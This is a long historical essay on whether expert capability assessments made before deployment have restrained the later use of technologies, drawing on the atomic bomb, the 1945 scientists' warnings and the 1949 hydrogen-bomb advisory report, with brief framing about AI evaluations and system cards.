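# Do capability assessments made before deployment restrain how a technology is later used?

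## What counts as restraint, and how to tell whether an assessment caused it

A capability assessment is a technical judgement by experts, made before a technology goes into use, of what it can do and what harm could follow. Two physicists wrote one about the atomic bomb in 1940. Experts have since assessed the hydrogen bomb, the editing of human embryos, facial recognition and, in the past few years, AI models. An assessment, whether or not it is correct, restrains people only if they were about to use a technology and held back, or used it differently, because of what the experts had found.

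The question matters now because AI developers routinely produce these assessments. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. They report the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the reasoning behind its release. The tests may have influenced the release, as many readers assume, but a system card usually appears together with the model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the assessment shaped the decision or was filed afterward. Older technologies are easier to study because their archives are often open and we know how they were later used.

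### Assessments, protests, forecasts and product tests

In an invented example, a company designs a cheap drone that sprays crops. Before sales begin, two of its engineers work out that the drone could carry several litres of liquid over a fence and release it above a crowd, and that the people below would have a few seconds' warning at most. The memo they send to the board describing these findings is a capability assessment.

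A bishop who declares that nobody should build machines for spreading poison is making a moral protest, and its validity doesn't depend on what the drone can carry. A market analyst who expects 200,000 of the drones on farms within five years is forecasting what buyers will do. A technician who checks that the battery does not catch fire is testing a finished product against a standard. By then someone has decided what the drone is for, and the test shows whether it does that job safely. The engineers' memo, by contrast, concerns a use that the company never intended.

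Scientists often assess a weapon and protest against it in the same document, which makes the document hard to classify. Drug trials are also hard to classify because they test a finished product but also give a regulator the grounds for deciding whether anyone may sell it.

### Four forms of restraint

Restraint means that someone refuses, delays, narrows or attaches conditions to a use that would otherwise have gone ahead. In the case of the drone:

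- Refusal: the board cancels the drone.
- Delay: the board puts off the launch for a year.
- Narrowing: the company sells the drone to licensed spraying firms and to nobody else.
- Conditions: anyone may buy the drone, provided that the buyer registers and the drone records every flight.

Some writers define restraint more narrowly. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves the term for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and treats delay separately. That definition suits the study of weapons that states gave up, but it would leave out most of what a company can do short of abandoning its product, so the wider definition works better for AI.

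A decision counts as restraint only if the use would otherwise have gone ahead. If a company cancels a drone that nobody wanted to buy, the cancellation doesn't count, even if the company cites the engineers' memo in its press release.

### Four questions for every case

To find out whether an assessment worked, one has to ask:

1. What harm did the experts foresee?
2. Did the finding reach the people who decided?
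3. Did it change their decision, compared with what they would have done without it?
4. How long did the change last?

An assessment can fail at any of these points. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in a 2001 collection on hazards that regulators were slow to control, names two of these failures. "Societal ignorance" means that nobody knows of the hazard. Before 1974, for instance, no one had proposed a mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. "Institutional ignorance" means that somebody knows of the hazard but the people making the decision do not.

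The same chapter describes a warning whose effect faded. In the 1960s the Swann Committee, a British expert group, foresaw many of the later problems with the routine use of antibiotics in livestock. Overconfidence in the drugs' safety then outweighed its advice, and research into the resistance it had feared did not follow until the 1990s.

Whether an assessment changed a decision is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the assessment, which historians call the counterfactual. An accurate assessment can reach the right people and still change nothing. Suppose that the engineers' memo is right in every detail and that all the directors read it, but the company has already signed a contract with the agriculture ministry, with a penalty for late delivery. Two directors ask questions, the minutes record that the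 board "noted" the memo, and the drone goes on sale on the planned day.

Now suppose that a rival's drone crashes into a fairground in the week the memo arrives, and the company's insurer withdraws its cover. The board postpones the launch for a year. It would have done so without the memo, but anyone who later finds records of the memo and the postponement, dated four days apart, could easily conclude that the memo caused the delay.

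*Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of the European Environment Agency's collection, describes several cases in which warnings or published evidence did not prevent a hazardous use. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would harm health. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner, but the country chose lead and the rest of the world followed. Some decades later, the manufacturer Johns-Manville used the solvent PCE to make plastic linings for drinking-water pipes, although a good deal of published science already pointed to its hazards. More than 700 miles of New England's water mains had these pipes, and no one discovered until 1976 that PCE was leaching into the water. David Ozonoff, who wrote up the case, observes that the science was never hidden but did not guide what anyone did.

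Genetically modified crops in Europe are a good example of restraint that had a cause other than an assessment. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to them rose by double digits in many countries, supermarkets removed them from the shelves, and national bans grew into a de facto moratorium across the European Union. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by AI Impacts, lists mad cow disease among the events that contributed, though it rates the disease's relevance to modified crops as low. If a scientist had warned against the crops in 1995, the restraint would have followed the warning, but the warning might not have caused it.

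Other possible causes of restraint need the same scrutiny as assessments. AI Impacts notes that before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. The accident therefore may not fully explain why no new American plant began construction for decades.

An assessment is more likely to have caused restraint if the plans on record changed after it arrived, if the deciders gave it as their reason in private papers, or if a comparable organisation that never saw it went ahead. Restraint that merely follows soon after an assessment is weak evidence. Public statements are not much better, since a company that postpones a product for commercial reasons has a motive to call the delay caution.

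### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that assessments made before use come too early to be of much help. While a technology is young, people can still change or stop it, but they know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason is what he called entrenchment, in which technologies that have spread come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

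This has exceptions, so assessors can sometimes answer the question about foreseen harm in time to use the answer. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* begins by observing that a new technology may do its harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel gives off. The article places most of the successes in managing environmental and safety risks over the past forty years in this category. Civil aviation and nuclear power are another group of successes. Engineers could not fully calculate the risks in advance, but competent operators ran a limited number of plants or standardised aircraft and could build in several layers of protection.

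The article's hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and governments respond, or where the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. A general-purpose AI model fits the last description fairly well. A test of whether the model helps someone grow a pathogen is an easier case, because biologists understand what the pathogen would do.

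Knowing early is not enough, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also argues that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment, the two formal attempts to inform such decisions in advance, have rarely succeeded. They drifted towards easier questions or became mere procedure. The article's explanation is that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, late and shared. The people who would benefit from an accurate warning therefore do not yet know that they would. This is a general judgement rather than a count of cases, but the history of leaded petrol fits it.

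Collingridge's best-known answer to his dilemma was to choose technologies and decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling think that writers who cite him undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping several options open. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. On this view, a delay or a condition has some value even if the assessment is wrong, because it keeps the technology easy to control while people learn more about it. It is less clear how much time this gives them. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) breaks the dilemma down into assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" meant.

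### Why no collection of cases gives a success rate

None of the three collections that look relevant can show how often assessments lead to restraint.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), the first volume of the European Environment Agency's collection, covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and overfishing. In many of these cases, adequate information existed well before regulators acted, often by decades and sometimes by more than a century. Either the information did not reach the right people early enough or they discounted it. The agency's director at the time, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Some of the warnings came from injuries in people already exposed, so they are only partly comparable to assessments made before use.

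All fourteen were warnings that nobody heeded in time. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases where authorities had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable example. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that others had described as false alarms. About a third involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Only four met their definition, which required that regulators had acted and that later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk was absent: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize.

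Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count supports a narrower conclusion, because the proportion of false alarms depends heavily on which warnings are included. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies over health warnings from between 1948 and 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. That is a much higher proportion of false alarms than Hansen and Tickner's four in 88. Mazur assessed warnings whether or not anyone had acted on them, while Hansen and Tickner counted only those on which regulators had acted. Neither figure measures how often a true warning led to restraint.

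Sorting warnings by outcome makes the gap visible:

| | Someone held back | Nobody held back |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was real | Harm averted, often with little left to record | Asbestos, leaded petrol |
| The harm was not real | Saccharin, swine flu in 1976 | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |

Calculating a success rate requires counting the cases in the top left cell, where the warning worked. Evidence for these cases tends to be missing because the injuries that would have proved the warning right never happened.

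Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied restraint directly by examining three technologies that promised great value but that people avoided or adopted slowly: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws the main lesson that social norms, especially when combined with enforceable regulation, can hold back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

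Heninger chose the cases because someone had held back, so they cannot show how often people do. Korzekwa also questions how tempted anyone was. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. In geoengineering, opponents object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but opposition to even small experiments prevents anyone from finding out, so the restraint came without the assessment.

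Maas examines a wider range of cases, covering strategic technologies that states or firms delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He finds that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict, and more common than people expected at the time. He also gives a total for nuclear weapons programmes: states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 and gave up most of them.

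Even that rate counts technologies abandoned for any reason. In some of Maas's cases, decision-makers thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and in others they quarrelled among themselves. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few. He also suspects that his list is missing cases, because weapons that were never built are much less documented than weapons that were used.

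To measure how often assessments restrain use, a researcher would have to list assessments before anyone knew how the technologies turned out, include the dull and forgotten ones, and follow each through to a decision. Famous cases cannot replace such a list because people remember them for what happened afterwards, as with the atomic bomb. But they can show at which of the four questions an assessment failed, and what was different when one did not fail.

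## The Frisch-Peierls memorandum and the atomic bomb, 1940 to 1945

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government concluding that an atomic bomb was possible and that Britain should start production at once. They also warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might rule out its use. The British and American governments acted on the finding that a bomb was possible, but by July 1941 the official advice no longer included the warning that civilian deaths might rule out its use.

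### What Frisch and Peierls calculated

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, isotopes that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. For several reasons, it seemed that this chain reaction could not power a bomb. In natural uranium, the uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons. Mixing in water slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235, but the reaction then takes so long that the uranium would burst its container and scatter after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

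In about February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235 (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Frisch and Peierls (1940) answered in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that it would explode. Fast neutrons would be enough to sustain the chain reaction, and each would cause the next fission within about three billionths of a second, so the lump would release much of the energy before it could fly apart.

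The lump has to be big enough, because in a small one too many neutrons escape through the surface. At the critical size, the neutrons gained from fission exactly balance those lost. Using a formula that Peierls had published the previous autumn, they put the critical radius at 0.8 times the average distance that a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres, which gives a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of 600 grams, or roughly a pound. They then estimated the energy E that a larger sphere would release before it expanded too far for the reaction to continue:

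E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

Here M is the mass of the sphere, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius, and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. The last bracket is zero at the critical radius, so a sphere just above that size releases little energy, and the energy rises steeply as the sphere gets larger. A sphere of twice the critical radius would weigh 4.7 kilograms and release about a tenth of its fission energy, equal to several thousand tons of dynamite. In their plain-language summary, Frisch and Peierls gave a figure of 1,000 tons and thought an explosion of that size would probably destroy the centre of a big city. The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful.

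The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed traces the error to the fission cross-section, a measure of how readily a neutron splits a nucleus, which they set too high. A higher cross-section means that a neutron travels less far before it hits a nucleus, and the critical radius shrinks in proportion. Since the mass depends on the cube of the radius, a radius about four times too small accounts for almost the whole error.

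The conclusion held anyway, because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms of metal. The mistake affected how much uranium-235 a factory would have to separate, and therefore the cost and the time. Frisch and Peierls had named the critical size as their one uncertainty. They said that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and proposed separating a small amount of the isotope to resolve the uncertainty. Reed judges the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a fuller study of the physics.

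### A warning and a reason to build

The explosion would also make the bomb's own material radioactive. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a day later it would still radiate as strongly as a hundred tons of radium. Most of it would drift on the wind in a cloud that would kill everybody in a strip several miles long. Rain would bring it to the ground, where it would stay dangerous for days. The victims would feel nothing for hours. They admitted that these figures were rough, since nobody knew how matter would behave in such an explosion, and they asked for more biological research.

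Frisch and Peierls therefore concluded that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered exploding it in the water near a naval base, but expected flooding and radiation to kill many civilians there too.

Frisch and Peierls also urged Britain to start producing the bomb as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with it. They reasoned that German scientists might be working on the same idea, since the relevant physics was already in print. No shelter could protect a population, and the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had succeeded.

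The warning and the advice are consistent, because a country can keep a weapon as a deterrent and never use it. But the more terrible the bomb sounded, the stronger the case for making sure Germany was not the only country to have one. An assessment of danger can therefore be a reason to build. The government also had to decide about production immediately, but could put off deciding about use until a bomb existed, when other people might be in charge.

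### From Birmingham to the Manhattan Project

The head of their department, Marcus Oliphant, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who led the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to assemble a group to investigate. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not join it, but Thomson arranged for them to serve as consultants. The group, code-named the MAUD Committee, reported in July 1941.

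The MAUD Report (1941) says that the committee started with more scepticism than belief but came to think that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. It recommended giving the work the highest priority. Its figure for the uranium, though far above a pound, was only a quarter of the modern value for the critical mass.

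Most American work on uranium at the time aimed to produce power. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton concluded that the best military use of fission would be to scatter radioactive material over an enemy. That summer Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, received a draft of the MAUD report. The official American history, *The Manhattan Project*, treats the draft's arrival as the programme's turning point. By November, Compton's committee (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) had also agreed that a bomb was possible. Britain's effort later merged with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

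The feasibility finding therefore did much to advance the bomb's development rather than restrain it. The Americans might have reached the same conclusion unaided, because they had been studying uranium since Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939. But a July 1941 report from their own advisers had disappointed Bush, and they changed their plans within months of reading the British report.

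### Where the warning about civilians dropped out

The MAUD Committee wrote that the ground near the explosion would stay dangerous to human life for a long time, but it left out the memorandum's judgement that this might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain. To illustrate the damage, it described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which involved no radioactivity. It counted the "moral effect", meaning the shock to enemy morale, among the bomb's advantages.

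After that, even the physical facts shrank from one stage to the next. The historian Sean Malloy, in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (2012), traced them through the American archives. Together with the British documents, his findings give this sequence:

| Date | Document or meeting | What it contained about radiation |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | A cloud would kill people for miles downwind, which might make the bomb unsuitable for British use |
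| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | The ground near the explosion would stay dangerous for a long time |
| May 1945 | Memorandum for the officers planning the raid | Lethal within about 0.6 miles; precautions for American aircrews and occupying troops |
| 31 May 1945 | Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use | Neutrons dangerous to at least two-thirds of a mile |
| 6 June 1945 | Report by the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to President Truman | Nothing |
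| 4 July 1945 | Britain's formal consent to use | Nothing |

J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, that developed the bomb, wrote the May memorandum after the Target Committee (1945) met in his office to choose which cities to bomb. The first discussions in Washington had concerned a military target, and Malloy, in *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (2007), finds that the assumption that the targets would be cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the committee looked for urban areas more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively.

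None of the scientists on the committee had a background in the effects of radiation on the body. In his *Memorandum on the Radiological Dangers of a Nuclear Detonation*, Oppenheimer (1945) gave the services involved in the operation a summary of the dangers and made recommendations only for the safety of Americans. William Penney, a British physicist on the committee, had touched on the subject in December 1944. He thought it attractive and realistic to eliminate much of a Japanese town's fire brigade by drawing the firemen into contaminated streets.

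Britain could still have vetoed the attack, because the Quebec agreement of August 1943 barred each country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. On 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the body that managed the partnership, that the British government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. The minutes record this consent in a few lines, with no conditions and no mention of civilians. They show no trace of the warning that Frisch and Peierls had addressed to the British government.

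### What the doctors knew

Malloy concludes that Manhattan Project scientists had meanwhile documented most of the serious radiation injuries that Japanese doctors later saw. The radiologist Robert Stone led a Health Division at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Compton was director and workers needed protection from the first nuclear reactor. Stone's researchers and others studied human subjects and found that radiation sickness and changes in the blood began somewhere between 20 and 100 roentgens, the unit of exposure then in use. Animals in their experiments developed fatal haemorrhages and tumours.

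Two of the division's scientists, Paul Henshaw and Robert Coveyou, unintentionally demonstrated this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. On 24 August 1945 they read a newspaper story about radiation sickness in Japan. Although they had no access to the victims or to details of how the bomb had exploded, they concluded from data gathered before Hiroshima that a great many people had probably received lethal or damaging doses in places where the blast might not have killed them. The British Mission to Japan later reported that even severely exposed people probably showed no symptoms for a day and rarely died within a week, the delay that Frisch and Peierls had foreseen.

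This knowledge did not inform the decision for several reasons. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the project, let people at each site know only what they needed for their own work, so the doctors knew little about the bomb and its designers knew little about the medical findings. Physicists also tended to believe that the body could recover fully from radiation damage. Blast was more familiar to military planners, who had codes for grading it and years of data from ordinary bombing. While preparing a forecast of the bomb's effects in December 1941, the chemist George Kistiakowsky left out radioactivity because ordinary bombs had no comparable effect.

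Technical advice reached Washington mainly through Oppenheimer, who showed little interest in what radiation would do to the Japanese. At the Interim Committee he mentioned neutrons once, but apparently said nothing about contamination or about gamma rays, which kill at a longer range. There is no evidence that anyone told the committee that survivors could fall ill later.

Groves had access to all the relevant information. On 25 July 1945 his chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, sent him a list of conditions under which American troops could safely advance past an atomic explosion, including a steady wind, armoured vehicles, masks and monitoring teams. Five days later Groves told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that he expected no damaging radioactivity on the ground and that troops could move through at once, on foot if desired.

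Malloy finds no sign of a coordinated plan to hide the facts. He suspects that Groves thought of the safety of workers and the effects of the weapon as unrelated subjects. Wellerstein, another historian of the bomb, largely agrees. In *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?* (2012), his review of Malloy's article, he describes Oppenheimer as a filter for Groves and Groves as a filter for the politicians. He thinks the people in between did not pass information up because they did not consider it important. He adds that a bomb exploded high in the air may leave little contamination on the ground, so Groves may have been overconfident rather than ignorant when he wrote to Marshall.

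### Would it have changed anything?

Malloy finds it hard to imagine Truman giving up the bomb, whatever his advisers told him. But he thinks knowledge of its radioactivity might have influenced how it was used, because the choice of targets, an explicit warning and a demonstration were all under discussion that spring. His best evidence comes from 1943, when Groves, Conant and Compton considered spreading radioactive material as a weapon in its own right. In their correspondence and reports, they compared it with poison gas, which Roosevelt had promised not to use first, and Groves wrote that he did not believe the United States would start such warfare. If they were reluctant to use radioactive material as a weapon, Truman might at least have hesitated to use a bomb that produced it.

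Wellerstein doubts that a forecast of radiation deaths would have changed the decision to use the bomb. Later estimates attribute about 15 to 20% of the deaths to radiation. The scientists could not have given a reliable figure in advance, and he thinks officials would have dismissed one that high. In any case, he argues, leaders who have accepted a massacre do not call it off because it may kill somewhat more people than they intended. The bombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 supports his argument. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* puts the death toll at 90,000, and the bombing of Japanese cities continued afterwards.

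Malloy's argument depends more on the kind of death than on the number, so the percentage doesn't fully answer it. Truman's journal is also inconclusive. On 25 July Truman (1945) wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at a military objective and at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Perhaps he cared enough about civilians that a briefing on radiation would have troubled him. But he was already describing an attack on a city as an attack on a military target, so he might have accepted the radiation too. Neither historian expects that he would have refused to use the bomb, but they disagree about whether he would have narrowed its use or attached conditions.

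The bombs exploded high above the ground, which reduced contamination. Malloy and Wellerstein both reject Groves's later claim that this restraint was intended. Oppenheimer had recommended a height of 1,850 feet because it would demolish the most light buildings, and he admitted in September 1945 that he did not know what would have been done if a stronger blast had required more contamination. Partly because of the height, most radiation deaths came from neutrons and gamma rays released in the first minute, not from the deadly cloud described in the 1940 memorandum.

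Knowledge of radiation's effects may have restrained people later. Malloy thinks the public's eventual understanding of those effects probably helped create the taboo that has discouraged the use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

### The warnings of 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told his staff in Chicago the next day, and a group under the physicist James Franck wrote a reply within ten days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was concerned less with the bomb's victims than with what would follow its use. It argued that other countries knew the basic physics and that America could not corner the world's uranium. It estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome America's lead and eight to ten to draw level. It warned that a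 surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If international control seemed hopeless, it advised against even a demonstration, because every month of secrecy would lengthen the American lead. The report combined a technical assessment with a political forecast. It came from the laboratory that housed the Health Division but did not mention radiation sickness. It mentioned poison gas only to observe that the public rejected gas even though it was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets.

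Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him that Stimson was away. Compton attached a critical covering note, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The question did reach the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that scientists disagreed, but that its members saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck had instead asked how a surprise attack would affect the world afterwards. The panel addressed this only briefly, saying that immediate use might save American lives and that those who favoured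 it thought it would improve international prospects. It also claimed no special competence in political and military problems.

The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. It confirmed that the target should be a war plant surrounded by other buildings, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The panel had also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used. The committee recommended only that Truman mention a new weapon to the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference, and none of this advice delayed or narrowed the attack.

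Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, also tried to reach the president directly. He had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to act on uranium, and in the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on. By 3 July Szilard had 59 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb at all in the present phase of the war. He then softened the petition to attract more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked that Japan first learn the detailed terms of surrender and have a chance to accept them.

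The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important".

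Truman heard about the wider danger from Stimson, whom he trusted. *The Decision to Risk the Future* (Kuznick, 2007) relates that on 25 April 1945 Stimson told him atomic bombs might completely destroy modern civilisation, and that Truman later recalled feeling the same fear. Truman authorised the attack despite this warning, which was general and did not include Franck's proposals, but he did not know the facts about radiation sickness when he did so.

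### After Germany's surrender

Frisch and Peierls had justified production by the fear of a German bomb, and scientists in America shared that fear. In 1942 some of them told Oppenheimer that the weapon might blow up the world. One of them, Rossi Lomanitz, remembered him answering by asking what would happen if the Nazis got it first. The same summer Oppenheimer's group worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton recalled deciding that if there was any such chance, nobody must ever make the bomb, even if that meant living under the Nazis. Further calculations removed the worry, and the work went on.

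Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, and the Target Committee met at Los Alamos three days later. Szilard and his co-signers wrote that the United States no longer had to fear an atomic attack in this war, and Franck's group stated that Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. By then there were other reasons for the project. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had recorded an agreement on possible use against Japan, listed in the State Department's *List of Papers*. The MAUD Committee had argued in 1941 that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon. The project had since cost $2 billion, and Franck's group felt obliged to answer the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money.

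Americans were still dying in the war with Japan, which gave the Scientific Panel a serious reason for using the bomb, though a different one from the reason for starting the project. Frisch and Peierls had recommended the bomb as a precaution against a specific threat, but they had not said what should happen if the threat disappeared. No committee in 1945 was assigned that question. The Interim Committee's task was to advise on how to use the weapon and on atomic policy after the war. Frisch and Peierls had both moved to Los Alamos by then, and they watched the first test on 16 July, ten weeks after Germany's surrender.

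## The scientists' report against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

On 30 October 1949 the senior scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They held official positions, and the government had asked for their advice. Unlike Szilard's petition, their report did reach Truman, within two weeks. He overruled them at the end of January 1950.

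### A reply to the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at about the time most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the test still astonished nearly everyone in Washington. York, a physicist, ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s.

Most of the proposed responses involved more uranium and more atomic bombs. The exception was the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It fuses light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones. Theorists had worked on the idea for seven years without a practical result. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the Commission's five members, urged his colleagues to pursue it with an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and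 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, were soon lobbying for it too.

At Strauss's request, the Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. Besides technical questions, the Commission asked the committee whether the nation would use a hydrogen bomb and what military value the bomb would have. The committee heard from diplomats, generals and physicists over a weekend. Every member attended except Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe.

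### Better than even odds

In the *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) and his colleagues described a weapon in which an atomic bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, which would then ignite a larger mass of deuterium. Theory could not show whether the larger mass would ignite, and only exploding a device would settle the question. They nevertheless gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

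If ignition worked, the bomb's power would have no natural limit, because its makers could keep adding cheap deuterium. A bomb that an aircraft could carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, and a ship could carry one of almost any size.

The committee was asked about a hydrogen bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, which would devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power, because a blast spreads in three dimensions but the ground has only two. For this reason the committee could not tell whether such a bomb would cost less than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed. It saw no chance that small hydrogen bombs would be economical.

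Much of the moral argument followed from that technical judgement. If a hydrogen bomb was worth having only if it was enormous, nobody could use one without destroying a whole city and its surroundings. The committee wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The committee also feared contamination on a very large scale.

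All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed an annex calling for an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for an effective reply, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example.

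Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex that used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. Under this policy, the president would declare it wrong to start developing the bomb and invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country close to having the weapon would have to test it and others would probably detect the test.

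The committee opposed the hydrogen bomb but supported other work on nuclear weapons. Its report recommended studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. It also supported "boosting", in which a small amount of fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

The Commission divided three to two. Its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman its memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), with the committee's views attached. In it, he and commissioners Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against development for the time being. Smyth added that a refusal was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb.

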